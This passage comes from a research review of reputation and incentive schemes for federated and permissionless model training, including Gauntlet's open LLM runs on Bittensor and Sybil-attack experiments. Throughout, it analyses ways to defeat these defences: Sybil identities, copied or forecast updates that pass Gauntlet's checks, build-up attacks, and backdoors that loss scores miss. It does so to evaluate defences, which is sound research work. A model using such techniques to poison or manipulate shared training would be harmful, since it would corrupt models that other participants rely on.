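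Earlier work on peer prediction found similar limits. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020), which used Correlated Agreement, shows that honesty is the most profitable choice while fewer than half the participants are hostile, but only if the honest participants' model is as good as possible. By the same formula, the limit falls to a third if their model is half as informative as the best one. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) designs payments under which a party's fake identities may lie individually but together still report what the party observed. It also finds that deterring coalitions of more than a third becomes exponentially expensive. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies sensors that report numbers. A coalition that adds the same bias to all its reports faces a smaller penalty as it grows, and none if it controls every sensor.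 The design relies on Sybil-resistant identities to prevent that level of control.

Witt and colleagues leave tests with Sybils to future work. In their main experiments, participants fine-tuned language models on general, financial, medical and programming data. Honest updates earned between 0.21 and 0.45, reversed ones between −0.37 and −0.46, and random or empty ones about zero. But the server always compared the attacker with an honest participant, so it never compared two colluding identities with each other.

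Participants who resubmitted an update from a few rounds earlier earned less than honest ones, but they still earned something. The theory assumes that a participant who does no work has no information, but old updates and public models contain some. Submitting a forecast of the combined update would probably earn money in the same way.

KFCA also gives small rewards for unusual data. When handwritten digits were divided very unevenly among participants, honest participants earned only 0.039. If one participant has data only on cats and another only on dogs, neither can confirm the other's report, and both earn about zero.

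### Auctions, separate weights and a single score

Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection*, make price part of reputation. In their scheme, SBRO-FL, participants bid for a place in each round, and the server picks the set with the best reputations that it can afford. Afterwards, a participant with a positive Shapley value gains reputation in proportion to

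$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\text{share of the total contribution}}{\text{share of the total bids}}\right)$$

Someone who provides 40 per cent of the value gains 0.86 by asking for 20 per cent of the money and 0.63 by asking for 40 per cent.

Fei and colleagues tested this with 40 participants, 32 of whom had 60 to 90 per cent of their labels flipped, and a budget that covered about four per round. On small photographs, SBRO-FL reached 58.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.2 for random selection from all participants and 61.2 for random selection from the eight clean ones. It did equally well when the worst participants made the lowest bids. However, they assume that bids are honest. The server pays participants what they bid, so a participant with a good record has a reason to bid more than its costs. They also didn't test the bidding rule separately from the rest of the scheme.

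*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) separates reward from influence. Rewards depend on contribution, speed and a record of reliability, while aggregation weights depend only on the current updates and favour unusual directions. A free-rider who fakes a good record therefore gains no lasting influence. Identical copies of an update also gain little weight, because they share the credit for a single direction.

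However, an attacker can get a lot of weight by submitting an update that points in a different direction from the rest. If nine honest updates point the same way and one harmful update is at right angles to them, the formula gives the harmful one almost half the weight. Sybils that each pick a different direction could get even more. The poisoning test used reversed honest updates, which lie along the usual direction and so don't get this advantage. The reversed updates reduced accuracy by 0.87 percentage points, compared with 1.29 under plain averaging. In tests with ten liars among 100 participants, the reliability check caught every liar when data was IID. With non-IID data, the settings that caught all the liars also excluded between four and ten honest participants. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that honesty is the most profitable choice or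 that the scheme resists collusion.

*FLAI Protocol*, by contrast, uses one score for both payment and aggregation weight. The score is the product of neighbours' ratings, the share of classes covered, promptness, the logarithm of dataset size, and reputation. In its experiments, free-riders earned less than 1 per cent of the rewards, or 8 to 10 per cent without the reputation factor. Ten colluding participants gained at most 7 per cent. Because one score sets both, colluders who increase their share of the rewards increase their share of the aggregation weight by the same amount. The paper reports no test with Sybils, and the logarithm gives participants a reason to split their data across several identities.

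### Whether early members keep their advantage

If past weight determines future reward, participants who joined first may stay ahead however good the newcomers are. The problem is worst when reputation is a running total, as in *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning*. Suppose one hospital has completed 100 good rounds when an equally good one joins. After another 100 rounds, the first still has twice the weight of the second. Even if the first hospital stopped contributing when the second joined, it would have the higher weight for the next 100 rounds.

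*Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) observes that rewards in proportion to contribution increase the advantage of participants with more resources, which discourages those with fewer. It proposes rewards that start out proportional but eventually give everyone an equally good model. The main advantage for large contributors is then getting a better model sooner, which may not justify contributing if their data is expensive to collect.

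Forgetting old scores is a simpler remedy. With a moving average and $\gamma = 0.9$, a newcomer who starts at 0.05 and always scores 1 reaches 0.9 after 22 rounds, however long the others have been there. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, each good update adds a fixed amount to a participant's reputation, and when anyone's reputation exceeds 1, the system scales down all reputations. If the leader always does well, this scaling works like a moving average, so newcomers gradually catch up.

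Newcomers can still lose money during the wait. In the earlier example with pay of \$2 per unit and honest scores of 0.9, a newcomer who starts at 0.05 loses money in each of the first eight rounds and breaks even overall only in the nineteenth. One who starts at 0.5 never loses money. But the *Co-Utility* scheme starts newcomers at zero to make whitewashing and Sybil attacks unattractive.

Cai and colleagues try to shorten the wait by setting a newcomer's reputation from its first five rounds. Newcomers then caught up with established participants in 20 rounds instead of more than 40. When a fifth of the participants were new, accuracy fell by 3.5 per cent instead of 9.7 per cent. The method also helps attackers, since they can behave well for five rounds too.

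SBRO-FL gives newcomers more chances to be scored by halving a participant's priority for each time the server has picked it in the last five rounds, so one picked three times has an eighth of its usual priority. This lowers accuracy somewhat if the participants made to wait are the best ones, but the budget limits how many newcomers, or Sybils, the server tries at once.

Separating reward from influence, as *MURIM* does, also limits the damage. Early members may earn more for the same work, but their record gives them no extra control over the model. They can still gain extra control if rewards are paid in tokens that carry votes. *FLAI Protocol* acknowledges that its governance, which sets the scoring parameters, could be captured unless it balances token-weighted voting with merit-based voting.

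## A working case: Gauntlet and open training of language models

Researchers usually test reputation schemes in simulations, often with a hundred or fewer participants. Gauntlet has run on the open internet, where anyone could help train a language model and earn cryptocurrency for it, without approval or identification. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A later run trained one with 72 billion parameters.

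Gauntlet's participants contribute computing power rather than data. They all train on text from the same public collection, which makes scoring much easier than in a federation of hospitals. Validators can test an update on the same data that produced it, and honest updates are fairly similar because no participant has unusual data of its own like the rare-disease clinic's.

The payments come from Bittensor, which Fortune (2025) describes as a decentralised marketplace for AI founded by Jacob Steeves. Bittensor consists of *subnets*, each of which pays for a different kind of work. Gauntlet ran on Subnet 3, which was called Templar at the time. *Validators* score the participants, and the blockchain pays participants according to their scores.

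### From an update to a weight

In each round, participants upload compressed updates to cloud storage that everyone can read. A validator picks a few participants at random, applies each of their updates to the model separately, and measures how far the loss falls on a sample $D$ of the training text:

$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(w, D) - L\big(w + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta),\, D\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each parameter should move. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than in actual training, because a single update is noisier than an average of many.

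Loss scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a participant who never changes how they work. But Lidin and colleagues found that the ranking within a round reflected the quality of the updates. The validator therefore treats each round as a contest and rates participants with OpenSkill. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, Templar uses OpenSkill's Plackett–Luce model, which suits games with many players. A player's chance of finishing first is their strength divided by the total strength of all players. The same rule then gives the remaining players' chances of finishing second. If five players have strengths of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the strongest has a 30 per cent chance of winning. OpenSkill raises the ratings of players who do better than expected, and changes uncertain ratings the most.

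The rating works as a reputation, but it doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. A sender loses no more rating for an update that would wreck the model than for one that finishes last by a tiny margin.

To check that participants do their own training, the system assigns each of them some text that they must include in their training data for the round. Training usually lowers the loss most on text the model has just seen. The validator compares the improvement on the assigned text with the improvement on random text, and keeps a moving average of the results:

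$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

If a participant improves more on its assigned text in 90 per cent of tests, $\mu$ settles at about 0.8. A participant that copies another's update should pass only about half the time, so its $\mu$ should be about 0.

These tests take a lot of computation, so the validator runs faster checks on a larger group. It checks that each update arrived within a short window at the end of the round and has the right format. To check that the participant's copy of the model is up to date, the validator compares two values the participant sends from each block of parameters with its own, and divides the average difference by the learning rate. Each round moves every parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the result is roughly the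 number of rounds the participant has fallen behind, and a participant with a result above 3 fails the check.

Whenever a participant fails any of the fast checks, the validator multiplies its $\mu$ by 0.75. (This helps a participant whose $\mu$ is negative, because it moves $\mu$ closer to zero.) The participant's score $s$ is $\mu$ times its OpenSkill rating, and its share of the reward is

$$\frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2}$$

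where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score. The $G$ participants with the highest scores each get an aggregation weight of $1/G$, and everyone else gets zero.

Suppose five participants compete for three places and $\gamma = 0.9$. One of them, Paula, has a rating of 25 and a $\mu$ of 0.78. Her update lowers the loss by 0.012 on her assigned text and by 0.010 on random text, so her $\mu$ rises to 0.80. If her rating stays the same, her score is 20. The others score 24, 18, 14 and 4. Paula's internet connection then fails, and she misses two uploads in a row.

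| Paula's situation | $\mu$ | Score | Share of reward | Aggregation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.80 | 20 | 27% | 1/3 |
| After one missed upload | 0.60 | 15 | 15% | 1/3 |
| After two missed uploads | 0.45 | 11.25 | 7% | 0 |

The first missed upload nearly halves her reward but not her weight, because she is still in third place. After the second, she drops to fourth and loses all her weight. If the other scores stay the same, she has to pass the assigned-text test three times to regain her place.

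### Two training runs

The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round, the system combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants, and the validators tested five participants. Lidin and colleagues supplied a basic training program that processed about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per round, but participants could modify it to process more.

The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained centrally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. On two other tests, the open model scored 71.4 and 59.2 per cent, and the central one scored 71.9 and 58.9. The open model's loss fell faster during the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues attribute to participants processing more data or tuning their settings. They estimate that the open run used 100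 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central one, so it may have needed more data to get the same result.

The Templar team, now called Covenant AI, later trained a model 60 times as large. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold.

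Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which excluded most volunteers. On average, 24.4 participants were active in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The maximum number of contributors in a round was 20. Participation was lower than planned, so the team had to extend the training schedule.

At least 70 different identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower limit on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one party can also own several identities, and nobody checked who was behind them, so the number of parties could be lower than 70.

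The next table compares Covenant-72B with two centrally trained models and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
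| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

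Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final phase with higher-quality data, which raised its score from 62.5. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much open participation reduced quality.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and leading models had improved greatly by the time Covenant-72B appeared. Clark estimates in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter about AI research, that the run used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the leading models.

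### What extra identities would gain

Gauntlet squares scores to discourage participants from splitting their hardware among many weak identities. Lidin and colleagues want someone with ten chips to produce one good update rather than ten poor ones. But a party still earns more by splitting in two if each identity's score, measured from the lowest score, is more than 71 per cent of the original. Ratings depend on rank rather than directly on the amount of work, so halving the hardware may not lower the score that much. In a simulation, a participant with twice the usual data got a clearly higher rating, but Lidin and colleagues didn't test splitting.

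Subtracting the lowest score also gives participants a reason to register an identity that performs badly on purpose. In Paula's group before the failure, the participant with a score of 14 gets 10.5 per cent of the reward. If that participant adds an identity with a score of −10, the other scores are proportionally closer together after the subtraction, and the participant's share rises to 15.9 per cent. The bad identity can get a negative score by making the model worse on its assigned text, which makes the identity fail the test nearly every time. Adding it wouldn't help if someone else already had such a low score.

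Squaring does not affect aggregation weight, which is the same for everyone in the top $G$. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, where $G$ was 15, an attacker would have had 6.7 per cent of the weight with one identity in first place, but 20 per cent with three identities in the bottom three places. An attacker therefore gains the most influence by spreading its hardware over as many identities as it can keep in the top 15.

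The cost of hardware limits this strategy but does not rule it out. Covenant-72B had about 17 contributors per round, so nine identities would usually have been a majority. At the minimum requirement of eight chips each, they would have needed 72 chips, which is a lot for a volunteer but not for a large company or a government.

Assigning each participant different text makes copying harder. If Paula copies Quentin's update, it reflects his assigned text, so it should do no better on hers than on random text. The short upload window also leaves her little time to copy. An ACE-style forecast of the next combined update would have the same problem, since it isn't trained on her assigned text.

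However, the test only measures which improvement is larger, not by how much. Paula could copy Quentin's update or forecast the combined one, then add a little training on her own assigned text. This might be enough to pass, even though most of her loss score would come from other people's work.

A party with several identities could also train once for all of them. Suppose one machine can process the assigned text of four identities in a round. It can then train on all of that text and submit the same update under each name, perhaps with a little noise so that the copies aren't identical. All four should pass, because the update reflects each identity's text. The party would get roughly four times the reward and up to four places in the top $G$ for one machine's work. Covenant-72B's assignments could overlap, which would make this even easier.

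### Attacks that remain

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks in the original system. A participant may do damage with a single update before its score falls, and the scoring may not detect some malicious behaviour. A loss score can miss backdoors, for example.

According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an attacker disrupted the whole subnet one Christmas Day by sending updates with very large values, and the developers worked for 48 hours to fix the problem. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the system scaled all updates to the same length before adding them up, then used only the sign of each parameter in the total. For Covenant-72B, it scaled updates relative to their median length. These measures stop a participant from dominating the total with a huge update, but an attacker can still concentrate its whole update on a few parameters.

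A build-up attack is also possible. The fast checks always include the current top $G$, which catches participants who build up a good score and then switch off their machines, but they don't measure whether an update is harmful. If 24 participants are active and the validator tests the loss of five per round, an established participant who starts sending harmful updates has about a one-in-three chance of getting through five rounds without a loss test. Even after a test, one bad result might not remove the participant from the top $G$.

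Neither run measured how well Gauntlet resists such attacks. The good benchmark results show that any attacks that took place didn't ruin the model, but ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal a backdoor. Nobody knows how many participants were hostile. During the Covenant-72B run, the system left out an average of 7.5 active participants per round. Some may have been attackers, while others may have had slow connections or faulty software. The simulations in the first paper covered a participant with extra data and one whose model was three rounds out of date, but no attackers.

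By contrast, *SENTINEL* (2026) tested a defence against more than 75 attack setups. The defence is designed for training in which participants hold different layers of the model. It compares the values passed between participants with moving averages to detect unusual ones, and it caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. A similar test of Gauntlet would need a known number of attackers and a comparison with simpler rules, such as averaging the updates of 15 randomly chosen participants who pass the fast checks.

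### Who chooses the top participants

Validators must stake Bittensor's tokens. Learn Bittensor explains that the blockchain combines their scores, gives more influence to validators with more stake, and filters out scores that differ too much from the majority. Splitting a stake among several validators shouldn't increase its owner's influence, but buying more tokens does.

This consensus protects only the rewards. In the original system, the validator with the highest stake alone chose the list of top participants and provided the official copy of the model. Participants had to follow its list, or their copies would drift apart from the validator's and they would fail the fast checks. If that validator was dishonest, it could fill the whole list with its own identities. Updates are public, so others could repeat the loss tests and might notice, but the system gave them no direct way to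 overrule the list. Lidin and colleagues describe the arrangement as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

Relying on one validator also caused practical problems. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, says the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave participants with outdated copies of the model. The team also couldn't measure exactly how much data participants processed, because participants sent only their updates.

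### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the model's release, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The evidence about the dispute is mainly the two sides' own statements, as reported by cryptocurrency news sites.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the claims of Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder. Three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade the network, but Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending payments to its subnets, removing its control over its discussion channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens at damaging moments.

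Steeves, also a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he couldn't suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running, and he put the sales at less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled upgrades.

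BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. Some background supports Steeves's account of the payments. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that Templar's own leadership chose to destroy nearly all the tokens meant for participants between training runs, when there was no full model to train. Covenant AI also had a large financial stake. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant AI sold 37,000 of Bittensor's main tokens, worth about \$10.2 million, after announcing its exit.

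Even if Steeves is right, his explanation shows a weakness in the incentives. He said that selling a subnet's tokens changes its payments, as any sale on Bittensor does. Gauntlet's formulas determine how participants share the reward, but not how much it is worth. If large holders sell and the reward falls below the cost of running the hardware, honest participants have a reason to leave. An attacker who doesn't need the money would then have fewer competitors for the top places.

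Subnet 3 continued without the company that had built its training system. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), by late April the remaining community had renamed the subnet Teutonic and was planning to train a trillion-parameter model.

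## How contribution-weighted schemes compare in experiments

Researchers can decide who attacks and when in a simulation, but not in Gauntlet's open runs. However, the main tests of earned reputation include no real Sybils, and Tertulino and colleagues, who ran the most thorough simulation with Sybils, did not test an earned-reputation scheme.

### Ten hospitals and up to fifteen Sybils

Tertulino and colleagues used 546,028 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records. They predicted which patients died in hospital (2.16 per cent of admissions) from seven facts, including age, insurance and number of diagnoses. They divided the admissions among ten simulated hospitals with very different data. In one of the random splits, hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions, and death rates ranged from 0.11 to 10.5 per cent.

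They measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model below 0.5 tends to rank patients in the wrong order. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.87 after 50 rounds and median aggregation reached 0.89. Plain averaging scored lower mainly because its model got worse late in training. In longer runs, using the model from the round that did best on held-out data raised plain averaging's AUC to 0.89.

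From round 10, between 2 and 15 Sybils joined the hospitals, and each claimed an average amount of data. They used one of three attacks:

- **Identical:** every Sybil sends the same list of random numbers.
- **Varied:** each Sybil adds its own random noise to that list.
- **Label-flipping:** each Sybil trains normally on 5,000 real records, but with deaths and survivals swapped.

Two identical Sybils lowered plain averaging to 0.83, and five lowered it to 0.57. The robust rules withstood five. The table gives the results when Sybils made up half the participants, and when five Sybils flipped labels.

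| Defence | Five label-flipping | Ten label-flipping | Ten identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.74 | 0.25 | Failed |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 | Below 0.5 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 | Below 0.5 |
| Norm clipping | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credentials, then plain averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All three robust rules failed when half the participants were Sybils, even though the server configured each rule for the true number of Sybils, as far as the rule allows. Norm clipping, which shortens updates to the median length, withstood ten identical Sybils only because the software took the lower of the two middle lengths when the number of participants was even, and that length still belonged to an honest hospital. With fifteen Sybils, the AUC fell to 0.44. Clipping did little against label-flipping because those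 updates already had a normal length.

FoolsGold, which lowers the weight of participants with similar histories, gave identical Sybils no weight, even when they made up 60 per cent of participants. Sybils with strong noise reversed this result, because they resembled each other less than the honest hospitals did. Five such Sybils had about a third of the weight when they joined and all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.46. The robust rules could still handle five Sybils, so here FoolsGold was worse than a simple median.

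The version of FoolsGold in this test left out the extra weight for influential parameters, which had helped it defend against disguised Sybils in Fung and colleagues' experiments. But those Sybils were meant to cause one particular error, and an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can disguise Sybil updates more freely.

No single amount of noise defeated every rule. With ten Sybils, a little noise still defeated the median (0.50), but not Krum or FoolsGold (both 0.89). Strong noise defeated FoolsGold but only weakened the median (0.79), and it didn't affect Krum (0.90) because it spread the Sybils' updates far apart. An attacker who knows the server's rule can therefore choose noise that defeats it, and the server can't choose the right rule in advance without knowing the attacker.

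### Credentials and hostile members

The credential system rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils submitted, whatever they contained. This result follows from the design, so the experiment confirms that the software works but doesn't test how hard it is to deceive a licensing board. If an attacker obtained ten false credentials, the hospitals would again be in the situation shown in the table.

Credentials also gave no protection against attacks by licensed hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues had the largest hospital, or the two largest, train on flipped labels from round 10 onward. They repeated each test three times.

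| Hostile hospitals | Credentials, then plain averaging | Credentials, then median |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 on average (0.89, 0.87 and 0.48) | 0.89 |
| Two | 0.41 on average (0.81, 0.22 and 0.20) | 0.89 |

Under plain averaging, these hospitals had the most weight because they had the most data. The median ignores dataset size, and one or two attackers among ten are well below the number it can tolerate. Credentials followed by the median also stayed at 0.89 with 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils outside the federation. This combination was the only defence in the study that withstood both outside Sybils and hostile members.

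That makes the median the best-supported choice for a federation of hospitals, but the test was fairly easy. At most two hospitals were hostile, and they flipped every label, which is a crude attack. A backdoor that affects only a few patients would be harder for the median to remove. The records also came from a single hospital system, and the researchers split them at random, stratified by outcome. The median did not reduce accuracy on this data. In Malkani's tests with real medical centres, however, median-type rules discounted the centres with the most unusual data, which an overall AUC might not show.

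### How *FLARE* weights participants

*FLARE* gives each update three scores:

- **Consistency** is a moving average of the cosine between the participant's updates and its own earlier ones.
- **Normality** is 1 if the update is close enough to the round's average, and falls towards zero as the distance grows.
- **Reliability** depends on how often the participant takes part and how steady its response times are.

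The reputation is a weighted average of these scores. The weights change each round to give more weight to scores that separate suspicious participants from the rest. The server excludes anyone whose reputation is less than half a threshold, and weights the others by reputation times dataset size.

The threshold starts at 0.5, rises as the model converges and falls when many participants look suspicious. Lowering it is meant to avoid excluding too many participants during an attack, but an attacker could exploit this by sacrificing some Sybils to keep others in. For example, if 60 per cent of participants looked suspicious early in training, the cut-off for exclusion would fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

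The algorithm, as printed, raises each participant's reputation by 0.05 or lowers it by 0.15 after every round, even if the server didn't pick that participant. An identity that does nothing would thus go from 0.5 to 1 in ten rounds. But when the server picks a participant, it replaces the stored reputation with a new average of the three scores. On this reading, the per-round changes mostly affect who gets picked and have little effect on how much an update counts. The consistency score does include past scores, but with a decay factor of 0.7, each loses about half its influence after two appearances.

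The experiments had 100 participants, of whom ten took part in each of 200 rounds. The next table gives accuracy when 20 per cent of participants were attackers. In the mimicry attack, each attacker mixes its honest update with a plausible fake and adds a small push in the same direction every round. In the collusion attack, attackers keep their updates within the normal range of honest ones.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | House numbers |
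|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Scaled-up updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Alternating | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| Collusion | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

*FLARE* handled crude attacks well. As the share of attackers sending noise rose from 5 to 30 per cent, accuracy on photographs fell only from 92.2 to 85.1 per cent. It did much worse against attackers who tried to look normal.

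*FLARE* compares its scheme with plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and three other defences, including one based on reputation. Its scheme is at or near the top of the accuracy curves, and the paper reports that robustness improved by up to 16 per cent. The scores it presents as detection results probably measure how well the model classified images, because one of them is 0.958 for a run with no attackers.

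The figures for digits look low. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) tested the trimmed mean on the same digits, with 20 per cent of clients using an attack designed for that rule. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, from about 98 per cent. The two papers divide the data differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a simple rule without memory may do at least as well as *FLARE* on digits.

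### Seven attackers among ten

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* uses a simpler formula. The server calculates the geometric median of the models it receives, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then turns each participant's distance $d$ from this point into a score:

$$\phi(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le 3 \\ (7-d)/4 & 3 < d < 7 \\ 0 & d \ge 7 \end{cases}$$

The reputation $r$ is a moving average of these scores, and the aggregation weight is proportional to $r\phi$. An update at a distance of 7 or more gets no weight, however good the participant's record is. This is a sensible protection against build-up attacks if harmful updates are that far away.

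In the main test, seven of ten participants were hostile. They flipped labels, added noise, reversed their updates or inserted a backdoor. The model had to recognise attacks in network traffic, using data from either a private 5G network or a public benchmark.

| Method | 5G network | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Bulyan | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| FLTrust | 74.0% | 80.7% |
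| Median | 71.2% | 57.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.3% | 86.8% |
| Plain averaging | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 49.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 22.9% | 52.1% |

There are several reasons to be cautious about these large differences. Bulyan, which selects updates much as Multi-Krum does and then takes a trimmed mean, came within 2.5 percentage points on the 5G data. Krum's guarantee allows for at most three attackers among ten participants, so a rule that builds on it shouldn't withstand seven. Most likely, the attackers pushed the model in different directions and never acted as a majority. One of the attacks is called "sybil", but it only adds large noise to a single participant's model, and no party controls several identities.

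Judging by the reported results, a model that labelled all traffic harmless would be about 88 per cent accurate on the public benchmark. Bulyan was barely more accurate, at 88.7 per cent, and detected only 29 per cent of the attacks, while the new method detected 92 per cent.

Some of the statistics don't fit together either. The paper states that its advantage over every other method is statistically significant, but six of the nine printed p-values are above the usual limit of 0.05. The trimmed mean on the 5G data has a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. A single model with those figures would be right at least 46 per cent of the time, yet the table gives 23. (The figures may come from different runs.)

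Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds of 3 and 7. Raising the upper one to 20 lowered accuracy to 72.6 per cent, and with thresholds of 10 and 20 it was 55.4 per cent. The paper attributes this to excluding too many honest updates, but higher thresholds exclude fewer updates, so it is more likely that harmful ones got in. Whoever sets the thresholds needs to know how far away the attackers' updates will be, though not how many attackers there are.

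### What the memory adds

Removing participants' past records from *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 84.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence for reputation than it looks, because the attackers in these tests didn't build up a good record first. If a participant's score is $\phi$ every round, its reputation approaches $\phi$ and its weight approaches $\phi^2$, so a server with no memory could get the same long-run weights by squaring the current score.

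A participant whose updates are always at a distance of 6 has a score of 0.25, and its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.06 as its reputation declines. Squaring the score would give a weight of 0.06 at once. In a build-up attack, where the participant behaves perfectly and then sends an update at a distance of 6, its good record raises the weight of that update to about 0.25. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of tracking past behavior from that of a harsher penalty, and the harsher penalty would work better against a build-up attack.

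In *FLARE*, removing the reputation steps lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, reputation made almost no difference against delayed backdoors and also added little in larger groups. As the number of participants grew from 20 to 100, the share of harmful updates the filter caught fell from 97 to 85 per cent without reputation and from 96 to 86 per cent with it.

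That paper also counts how many honest updates each defence discards, which is unusual. During the backdoor tests, SSMTD, a reputation scheme that scores similarity to a reference model, discarded about 47 per cent of honest updates, almost twice as many as Multi-Krum. With IID data, this made little difference to the model's accuracy, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would miss it. It would still matter to participants who lose rewards whenever the server discards their updates.

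### Five kinds of defence

The next table brings together the results so far. "Controlled entry" covers credentials, puzzles and deposits.

| Kind of defence | What it assumes | What breaks it | What it costs honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory (median, trimmed mean, Krum, clipping) | Most identities are honest and send similar updates | Sybils that reach half the participants; small biases repeated over many rounds | Unusual updates lose influence |
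| Trusted data (Zeno, FLTrust) | The server's examples resemble everyone's data | Skewed or poisoned examples; backdoors that leave the score unchanged | Someone has to supply the data; rare data may get no weight |
| Earned reputation | Scores reflect harm, and good behaviour continues | Forecast updates; build-up attacks; many identities with good records | Newcomers and participants with rare data start or stay low; the server has to track everyone |
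| History similarity (FoolsGold, SybilWall) | Sybils resemble each other more than honest participants do | A lone attacker; Sybils that add enough noise | Participants with similar data can lose all their weight |
| Controlled entry | The issuer is honest, or identities cost more than they are worth | A deceived issuer; a rich attacker; hostile members | Fees, computation, waiting or loss of anonymity |

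Controlled entry is the only kind that limits the number of identities without judging their updates, so it combines well with the others.

### How realistic the tests are

Weak tests are common in this field. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 per cent relied only on the standard set of handwritten digits. About 40 per cent used simple attacks such as noise or flipped labels, and about half used IID data. Only 4 per cent reported results for individual participants. Digits are a poor test because attacks barely reduce accuracy on them. The tailored attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than a point on digits, but by up to 50 points on other images.

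*SoK* (2025), a benchmark study, reports that most researchers test attacks and defences in isolation, often with inconsistent settings. Comparing the accuracies in their papers is therefore not a reliable way to rank *FLARE*, Hybrid Reputation Aggregation and FoolsGold.

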